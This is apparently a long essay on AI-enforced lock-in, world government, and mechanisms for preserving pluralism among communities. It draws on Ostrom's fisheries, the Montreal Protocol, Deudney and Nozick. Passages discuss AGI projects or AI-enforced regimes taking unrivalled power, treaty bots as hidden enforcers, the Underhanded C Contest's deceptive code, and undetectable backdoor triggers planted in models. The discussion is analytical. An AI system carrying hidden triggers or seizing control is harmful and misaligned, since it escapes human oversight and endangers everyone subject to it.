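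Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might be able to enforce its constitution with only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving its territory to settle empty parts of space. People could mostly live as they liked under such a regime, but a community that hated the constitution would have nowhere else to go.

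An institution that enforces pluralism could still allow change. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to make it stable against every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting and moral reflection.

This procedure is the same whatever the text contains. The goals that Finnveden and colleagues think an AI could preserve include making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering one religion, and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted, and that group could be a single dictator. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with its copies. Without outside interference, the regime could last indefinitely. A later dictator might not need police, since he could design new citizens to approve of him.

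The procedure may even suit a dictator better than a pluralist. Interpreters of a constitution that protects many ways of life have to settle disputes between those ways of life, and they can honestly disagree about how. A copy of the dictator only has to say what the dictator wants, although copies of an ambitious man might not obey one another.

Nobody can build such a constitution yet, because nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues expect a solution given enough time and effort. They are more confident that a society could be stable for millions of years than for trillions, partly because it might meet aliens.

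The argument also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. An AI-enforced constitution would therefore still create an unrivalled power, though it might limit what that power could do afterwards. The danger would be greatest while the founders were still deciding what the constitution should say.

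### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people who want to keep the future open need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. If nobody did this, he argues, the ideologies that produced the greatest military powers and tried to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others.

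William MacAskill would protect free speech, encourage political experiments, and perhaps limit how populous any country could become, much as antitrust law limits companies. Ideally, people would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values.

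Constitutional law has a similar paradox. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which removes one option to keep many others. But a German court can rely on the German state to enforce its rulings, whereas a limit on national populations would need an enforcer that could make the largest country comply.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that MacAskill recommends institutions strong enough to become what he fears, a power that takes over the world and freezes its values. Hanson agrees that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if people gave a central body the power to regulate competition. He suspects that many people support such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would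 lose in open competition.

He also doubts that immortality keeps values fixed, since firms, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change, and even software decays. If AI systems drift in the same way, both AI-enforced constitutions and AI-enforced dictatorships would eventually fail. Restarting the original AI is meant to prevent this drift, but nobody has tested whether it would.

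Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) argues that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that can prevent empire and sustain diversity without permanent war. This challenges the claim that only an unrivalled power can restrain the strongest actor. The argument would be stronger with an example of institutions that held even when one member could outproduce all the others, a situation AI might create.

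### Objections to world government

A world government is the most familiar kind of singleton, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* reports that practically nobody in the theoretical debates it surveys endorses a centralised, coercive world state. The political scientist Alexander Wendt is a partial exception because he argues that a world state is inevitable.

The law professor Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, objects that people harmed by a world government could not leave it. He also thinks that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government. The ability to leave matters especially to small communities such as the Hutterites, who kept their way of life by moving from one country to another. Moving would not have helped them if every country had answered to the same ruler.

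In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that global governance might decay as past empires did, and notes that strict regulation has greatly raised the cost of nuclear power. He also expects a world government to promise more than it can deliver. But he argues that, with no outside threats, it could preserve itself even if it did harm.

Later he worried more about competent government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says the most worrying scenario is a world government that is good at pursuing bad values. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that weak governance may be a big reason why past societies competed and adapted so much. Yet he also says stronger governance is the most promising solution he can think of to cultural drift, his term for cultures changing in harmful ways. Decay is probably the lesser danger to pluralism, because some communities might outlive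 a failing government.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite on the problem of succession, is most worried about totalitarianism. On Econlib (2005) he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Finnveden and colleagues report his view that Soviet party members also lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and AI could remove the problem of succession.

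In a passage quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He argued that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

His 5 per cent is a guess, and it allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms. If the chance of a lasting world government were 25 per cent, and totalitarianism could spread worldwide only through one, his figure would imply a 20 per cent chance that such a government becomes totalitarian. Somin, also guessing, writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that even after a world government has formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50 per cent, but still high enough to give people pause.

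### A world government that nobody planned

These objections assume that people will decide whether to create an unrivalled power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers how one might arise by default. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whom it obeys, and the simplest choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then improved itself quickly enough, the project might automate almost all of the economy and build an army. It might also disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up, so that other people would have power only if the project gave it back.

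MacAskill and Hadshar don't know how fast AI would improve, and they note that other countries could resist by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. They offer recommendations that they hold only weakly and that address only this scenario:

- A government should lead the project, because a company's AGI would answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders.
- Several democracies should share control, so that the others can oppose any member that becomes authoritarian.
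- The arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years.
- Countries outside the project should share the benefits and get credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the AI or attack the project.

They would exclude authoritarian countries from control partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global democracy. They also argue that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters adds much more moral diversity than moving from hundreds of millions of voters to 8 billion. But the number of voters doesn't show which ways of life are represented. A religion whose members all lived in excluded countries would have no vote, however many voters the coalition had.

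MacAskill and Hadshar's voting rule addresses a similar problem to the one this kind of government would be meant to solve. After AGI, a country could multiply its population by creating digital citizens or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If every person had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. They would therefore give each country a fixed share of the votes, based roughly on its size at the start. Like the Peace of Westphalia, this rule preserves existing positions and leaves out everyone who doesn't already have one.

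The promise to renegotiate may be the hardest to keep. An interim government with superintelligent AI could use its term to secure a longer one, as in Forethought's "lock-in escape velocity". The members would need a way to remove it that the AI could not block.

### Bleak competition or oppressive control

Some remedies for competition frighten Carlsmith, including enforced limits on reproduction, growth, military power and technological progress, and a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He compares these remedies to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him.

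He is unsure whether such control is possible. The controllers would have to foresee conflicts among themselves and keep their values from drifting without forbidding everyone to learn. Selection would also continue at many levels. A police department that came to value its own growth, for example, might gain power over departments that didn't, so the enforcer could become more locust-like from within.

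Carlsmith also warns that people who ask for more control tend to picture the best version of it, but may get incompetence, stagnation, uniformity or outright tyranny. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values. When a listener said this sounded like how liberal democracies already handle capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that his view was not far from that.

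Carlsmith notes that people might want similar control for reasons other than pluralism, such as stopping sadists or keeping dangerous technology from spreading. The post *Singleton* argues that a world government would make nuclear war less likely and pandemics easier to manage. But a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would also be a catastrophe, so the post concludes that whether to want a world government depends on how likely despotism is. Assadi similarly warns that trying to stop value erosion may raise other risks.

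### Comparing the two dangers

The available probabilities don't settle which danger is greater. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. If a world government had a one-in-five chance of becoming totalitarian, and a totalitarian future were worth nothing, creating one would also reduce expected value by 20 per cent, even if it otherwise worked perfectly. The two options would then be equally good, and slightly different guesses would favour one or the other. If a tyranny tortured its enemies on a large scale, its future could be worse than nothing.

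The savers need centuries to own almost everything, while a project with a decisive lead in AI might establish a global tyranny much sooner. This is a reason to wait before creating an enforcer, but the other communities can enforce a cap only while they are strong enough. If AI raised returns tenfold, the savers would reach the 40 per cent cap in about five years instead of 36.

Erosion is also easier to reverse, at least early on. While the music lovers still exist and own something, they can save more, find allies or benefit from a change in technology. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, foreign armies invaded or subjects rebelled, and an AI-enforced world tyranny could be safe from all three. If erosion is the only threat, people have some time to correct their mistakes, but they might never be able to correct a mistake in designing an unrivalled enforcer.

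An unrivalled power could still emerge if nobody creates an enforcer. Once the savers own almost everything, they can impose their values on the rest if they act together. The objection to enforcement then applies to free competition as well. The communities would have some say in the design of an enforcer they created in year 10, but none in what the savers did three centuries later.

Someone who prefers to create an enforcer must believe that some values have a lasting advantage that others can't copy, that territory is hard to defend, and that a good founding agreement is likely to hold. Someone who would rather accept the competition can reject any of these beliefs, or hold all three and still think a permanent tyranny would be so much worse than a bleak competitive world that even a small chance of it is too high.

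People who are unsure have a reason to prefer an enforcer whose powers expire, as MacAskill and Hadshar propose. That helps only if someone other than the enforcer can make the powers expire.

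## Ways to enforce pluralism without a single ruler

People have often tried to restrain the strong without appointing a ruler who could later turn on them. Fishers have policed one another, states have signed treaties, and political theorists have designed constitutions in which each power limits the others. More recent proposals rely on jointly built machines. After advanced AI, any such arrangement would have to handle a member that grows much stronger than the rest, as the savers do, and kinds of actor that its members did not foresee.

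### Users who police one another

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), she starts from a standard game in which two herders share a meadow. If both limit their herds, each earns 10, and if neither does, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Whatever the other does, each herder does better by overgrazing, so both end up with nothing.

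The usual remedy for overgrazing is a government fine, say of 2. This works if officials always fine the right person. Suppose they get 30 per cent of cases wrong, letting some overgrazers off and fining some careful herders. Next to a careful neighbour, a careful herder then earns 9.4 on average and an overgrazer earns 9.6. Both herders therefore overgraze and lose 1.4 each, which is worse than having no government. Officials have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for careful grazing to earn more.

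Ostrom's alternative is a contract that the herders write themselves and pay an arbitrator to enforce. Either herder can refuse to sign, so neither risks ending up worse off than before. They also watch each other without pay, since each loses when the other cheats. Distant officials lack the herders' knowledge and motive. When Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had managed for generations, some of these governments hired too few foresters and paid them so little that bribes became common, which left the forests open to anyone.

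### The fishers of Alanya

About 100 people fished off Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, in the 1970s. The best sites were few, and crews set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. Some fought over sites. In the early 1970s, members of the local cooperative, to which about half the fishers belonged, began trying out a rota. After more than a decade of trial and error, they had settled on these rules:

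- Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative. They also list the named sites, which they space so that one net doesn't block the next.
- They draw lots for their starting sites.
- From September to January, each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May, when the fish swim back the other way, each boat moves one site west.

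According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025), the fishery had 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. Fishers who drew no site mended their nets, rested or fished with longlines until their turn came in the rota.

The fishers deposit the signed agreement with the mayor and the gendarmes, but it isn't legally binding and they enforce it themselves. Whoever has a good site that day will be there early, so anyone else who tries to fish it will run into him. The other fishers support the rightful user because they want the same support when they have a good site. They have dealt with the few breaches in the local coffeehouse, sometimes with threats of violence.

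Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, works out when such a lottery enforces itself. Suppose one site yields 14 and another 6, and two boats on the same site split its catch. A fisher who draws the poor site gets 6 if he obeys and 7 if he crowds onto the good one, so the lottery alone does not give him a reason to obey. But if the rightful user has more than a one-in-seven chance of catching him and driving him off with nothing, he does better to obey. In Alanya the chance of being caught was close to 100 per cent, and watching took no extra effort because the fishers were already there. Under the rota, a boat that stays on a good site also takes a different neighbour's turn every day.

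The Alanya fishery, which Ostrom presents as a case of self-government, relied on state enforcement early on. Çelik and Sağbaş (2020) interviewed fishers there for *Ortak Malların Yönetilmesi ve Ortakların Trajedisi*. They report that in the 1960s prominent local people had taken the best fishing grounds for themselves. When the other fishers founded the cooperative in 1969, the prominent families refused to join because its rules would end their control. The founders then went to the district gendarmerie, which used the law to make the families join.

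This account rests on long interviews with nine fishers, partly about events half a century old, so the details are uncertain. If it is right, the fishers could police one another only after an outside power had dealt with the strongest of them. Ostrom says one reason groups fail to change their rules is that powerful people gain from the existing situation. Acheson (2011) notes that her book also covers systems that failed, including other fisheries in Turkey. Fishers sometimes have legal backing. At the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon, according to SES Library, Turkish law gives the cooperative exclusive fishing rights, and its members patrol the boundaries. The four communities have no gendarmerie, and by year 296 the savers would have little reason to fear the coffeehouse.

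Alanya also faced a new kind of actor, the tourist industry. Çelik and Sağbaş found about 50 people still fishing there. Kaivanto writes that tourism had completely displaced fishing by 2005, but Çelik and Sağbaş have better evidence because they talked to the fishers. Still, the fishers had not needed a lottery since the early 2000s, because fewer people wanted to fish. The rota could stop one fisher from taking another's site, but it didn't affect how many people preferred to work in hotels.

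### Treaties with weak penalties

Some treaties work even though no court can force the strongest state to obey. In 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in fridges and spray cans. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later versions phased CFCs out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world now makes about 99 per cent less of the chemicals the treaty covers.

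The members of the Montreal Protocol enforce it together, mainly through trade. They agreed not to buy CFCs from countries that stayed out, so staying out meant losing customers. Rich members pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes. If a member misses its targets, the others first ask it to explain and offer help. As a last resort, they can suspend its rights under the treaty. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the others gave it money and limited its exports.

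The United States, the strongest member, wanted the treaty. Its government estimated that the country would gain far more than it paid even if it cut CFCs alone, because a thinner ozone layer causes skin cancer. The savers have the opposite incentive, since a cap on their growth would deny them the one thing they want.

Some people offer the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI because good substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed it, and the deadline pushed companies to develop them. Sceptics answer that CFCs were a small part of the economy and that no treaty has ever held back a technology as valuable as advanced AI. The sceptics have the stronger case, though the deadline shows that a ban can lower the cost of complying with it.

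New offenders can appear under a treaty too. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, should have been falling, but they rose from about 2012. Scientists noticed because stations around the world sample the air, and they traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. Emissions dropped again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Weak enforcement was enough here because the emissions could be measured and a government could reach the offenders. Extra AI workers in a data centre leave no trace in the air, although they do use a lot of electricity. If an AI system answered to nobody, there would also be no government to pressure into stopping it.

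### Powers that restrain one another

A treaty leaves each government as powerful at home as it was before. In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney would build the restraint into government itself. He argues that republican thinkers looked for arrangements that avoided both having nobody in charge and having a master. He calls such an arrangement a "negarchy", in which the parts can stop one another but none can command the rest.

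Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias, while the federal government had a small army and divided its powers among three branches. The states could therefore resist the federal government, and it could keep them from fighting one another. Deudney thinks the area that needs such restraints depends on how easily people can destroy each other. He argues that nuclear weapons have extended that area to the whole planet, and he wants states to restrain one another's weapons rather than hand them to a world state.

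Each part enforces the rules against any other part that overreaches, including the centre. This depends on the parts staying roughly equal, and in the American case they did not. In 1790 the northern and southern states had about 2 million people each. By 1860 the free states had about 19 million and the slave states 12 million, which implies a growth gap of only about 0.6 per cent a year. New states also threatened the balance, so Congress often admitted free and slave states in pairs, until California joined alone as a free state in 1850. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state, and southern states began to secede. Like Fearon's declining state, they had no way to hold the growing side to a promise not to use its strength.

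The balance had also protected slavery. Nearly 4 million people were enslaved when the balance broke down, and they had the most to gain from its collapse. An arrangement that lets each part veto the others protects each part's practices, including unjust ones.

The four communities could form a council and give each community one veto, which it would keep however poor it became. The vetoes would work as long as the savers preferred obeying to fighting. The council would also need a rule about new members, because a community that split into ten could claim ten vetoes.

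### Treaties that machines enforce

Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", AI systems that rival powers would build together, designed only to uphold the agreement between them. Unlike an AI that enforces a whole constitution, a treaty bot would not act on matters outside the treaty. Engineers from every side would watch each stage of its construction, from the choice of training data to the chips it runs on, and no party could alter it alone.

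A treaty bot might not need an army if each party put money into escrow, as Ord suggests for moral trades. The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. A party that would gain 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of being caught will cheat unless it has more than 20 at stake. The deposit also has to grow with the party's wealth. If the savers hand over a tenth of their wealth in year 10 and the deposit earns nothing, ninety years later it is worth about a seventh of 1 per cent of what they own, which they can afford to lose.

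A bot that relies on force also has to keep up with the strongest party. Suppose each of the four communities gives it a third of their wealth, so that the bot owns a third of the world and each community owns a sixth. If the bot reinvests everything, it stays twice as rich as the savers forever, so it can probably always stop them. But if it only keeps the peace, the spending communities' shares of wealth still shrink, and the bot ends up with about two-thirds of the total. The communities would then have created a power with no rival, and their safety would depend on whether its goals really were limited to what the treaty says.

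The Underhanded C Contest shows how hard that would be to check. Entrants write a program in C that looks innocent to a careful reader but misbehaves. The 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a disarmament non-profit, was about inspecting warheads. Two countries want to confirm that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, so a program compares its gamma-ray readings with those of a known warhead and reports only whether they match. Entrants had to make the program accept some fakes, which would let a country dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. Linus Åkesson won with a short, tidy program in which two files used the same name for a type of number but gave it different sizes, so the program misread the data it was comparing.

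A suspicious expert could have found Åkesson's trick because the program was short and readable. But an AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can yet read its goals from them. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

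Building the bot together gives every party's engineers a chance to hide something in it, and the most skilled party has the best chance. The parties could reduce the risk by making the training repeatable, so that each could run it on its own machines and check that the result was the same. That would expose secret changes to the model, but not a trick hidden in training data that everyone had approved. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if possible, might help people coordinate, and the parties might use it on the engineers. None of these methods yet exists in a form a state would trust with its survival.

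New actors are also a problem for a treaty bot. If a breakaway colony or an ownerless family of AI systems grows up outside the treaty, the bot can either leave it alone and risk that it overtakes everyone else, or act against it and begin to govern actors who never signed.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considers what communities might be like if someone kept the peace between them. He thinks people differ too much for any one society to be best for all. In his "framework for utopia", people may form whatever communities they like, as long as members join voluntarily and can leave. A community may ban private property or certain books among its members, but the framework as a whole may not.

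Someone has to stop communities from invading one another, settle their disputes and protect the right to leave. Nozick gives this job to a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. He also sees a problem with children, who did not choose their community and need to learn that other communities exist. Advanced AI would worsen this problem if communities could design members who never wanted to leave.

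Nozick distinguishes existential utopians, who only want their kind of community to exist, from missionaries, who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and imperialists, who would force everyone to. His framework has room for the first two. Imperialists will oppose it, and Nozick accepts this because no arrangement can satisfy people who need everyone else to live as they do.

This is a good reason to refuse the imperialists' demands, but refusing them takes power. If an imperialist community becomes richer than the minimal state, the state can't hold it back. Agents with locust-like values could do even better without breaking any rules, by buying what others sell and settling empty land. Missionaries also become more worrying if AI makes persuasion nearly irresistible.

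### Recent versions and the right to leave

*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revisits Nozick's idea for a world with advanced AI and compares futures by how well each community passes on its culture and how open its borders are. If borders are open and cultures are weak, one culture may spread everywhere, while closed borders keep each culture safe but prevent its members from leaving. Ramsahoye wants strong cultures with fairly open borders. In a section of the same article, Aaron Aggarwal points out that the filters and border controls that keep an aggressive culture out also keep dissenters in. He considers it an open question whether a community could block only the aggressive influences.

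In Ramsahoye's version, a democratic world federation enforces pluralism. It would guarantee people's right to move between communities and would contain cultures that try to expand. If new technology made it easier to spread a culture than to resist one, Ramsahoye thinks containment would fail, and the federation might have to exclude such cultures or even eliminate them. Ramsahoye wants the transition to be voluntary, but would let the federation nonviolently dismantle regimes that trap their people. Ramsahoye expects the arrangement to last because every member does best by upholding it. That could be true of the music lovers, but Ramsahoye doesn't explain how it could be true of a culture that wants above all to grow.

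*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals, points out that people can have a right to leave even the strongest community only if some higher authority can overrule that community, and that nobody can leave the higher authority. Liberal states already work like this, but they don't have to control anyone vastly more capable than their own police. The survey also notes that faster-spreading values could crowd out the rest even if everyone were free to leave.

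People who leave also need somewhere to go and something to live on. The Hutterites own their property in common, so a member who leaves usually takes very little. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused a share of a colony's assets to men the colony had expelled after they joined another church. The ruling makes it costly to leave, but letting people take a share would reduce the colony's wealth. If 1 per cent of the music lovers left each year and took their share, the community's wealth would grow at about 2 per cent a year instead of 3. A strong right to leave can therefore make a small community disappear sooner.

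Some people hope to avoid a single enforcer by copying symbiogenesis, the process in which separate organisms merge into one. Mitochondria, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. In one version, each community would have its own AI steward that cared only about that community, and the stewards would gradually learn to cooperate in larger bodies. Critics expect the stewards to lose to AI systems without such limits, because the resources a steward uses to look after people would put it at a disadvantage. If a rule forced every system to look after some people, each would use as few resources as possible to do so, and neglect would be easier to hide than to detect. Mitochondria aren't a very reassuring precedent either, since they have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside the cell.

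### How little enforcement would be enough

**Protecting holdings.** The least an enforcer could do is prevent theft and invasion. This would not stop the savers from overtaking everyone else, because their wealth grows faster. A community's property can be safe while its share of total wealth approaches zero.

This may matter even to a community that cares only about its property, because someone has to pay the enforcer. If every community pays in proportion to its wealth, the savers contribute a quarter of the enforcer's budget at the start and 99 per cent by year 296. The enforcer would then have little reason to side with the music lovers in a dispute. A community's property can therefore become less secure as its share of total wealth falls, unless the enforcer has income the savers can't cut off.

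**Dividing unclaimed resources.** An enforcer could also divide up resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. If territory is easy to defend, it might have to do this only once. But the music lovers might still sell their galaxies to the savers to pay for concerts. Letting owners lease their resources but not sell them would prevent this. The biblical book of Leviticus has a similar rule, under which land returns to its original families every fiftieth year, so a buyer pays only for the harvests until then. Historians don't know whether anyone followed it.

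If the four communities redivided all their wealth equally every 50 years, the savers' share would rise from 25 to about 47 per cent between redivisions and then fall back. But each time, someone would have to take almost half of what the savers owned. Dividing only unclaimed resources avoids that confrontation but leaves nothing for communities that form later. The enforcer could reserve some territory for them, but it would have to judge which newcomers deserved it.

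**Limiting reproduction.** The most intrusive option is to limit the growth of populations, wealth or the number of AI copies. An enforcer would only need to equalize growth rates, for instance with the kind of tax on savers that a singleton could levy.

To enforce pluralism, the enforcer has to know what happens inside each community. Even counting children can lead to abuse. Under China's one-child policy, officials forced women to have abortions and sterilisations. Counting AI copies would mean inspecting computers everywhere. A uniform limit on births would also hurt some groups that pluralism is supposed to protect. The Amish, for example, would shrink if they had families of average size.

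A narrower rule would protect everyone's holdings, divide up space, and limit growth only for a community that passed a threshold such as the 40 per cent cap. The growth limit would never affect the Amish. The enforcer would have to inspect only the richest community closely, though that community would also be the most able to refuse. Unless it also measured how much computing power each actor controlled, the enforcer would miss a family of AI systems that copied itself and owned nothing in its own name.
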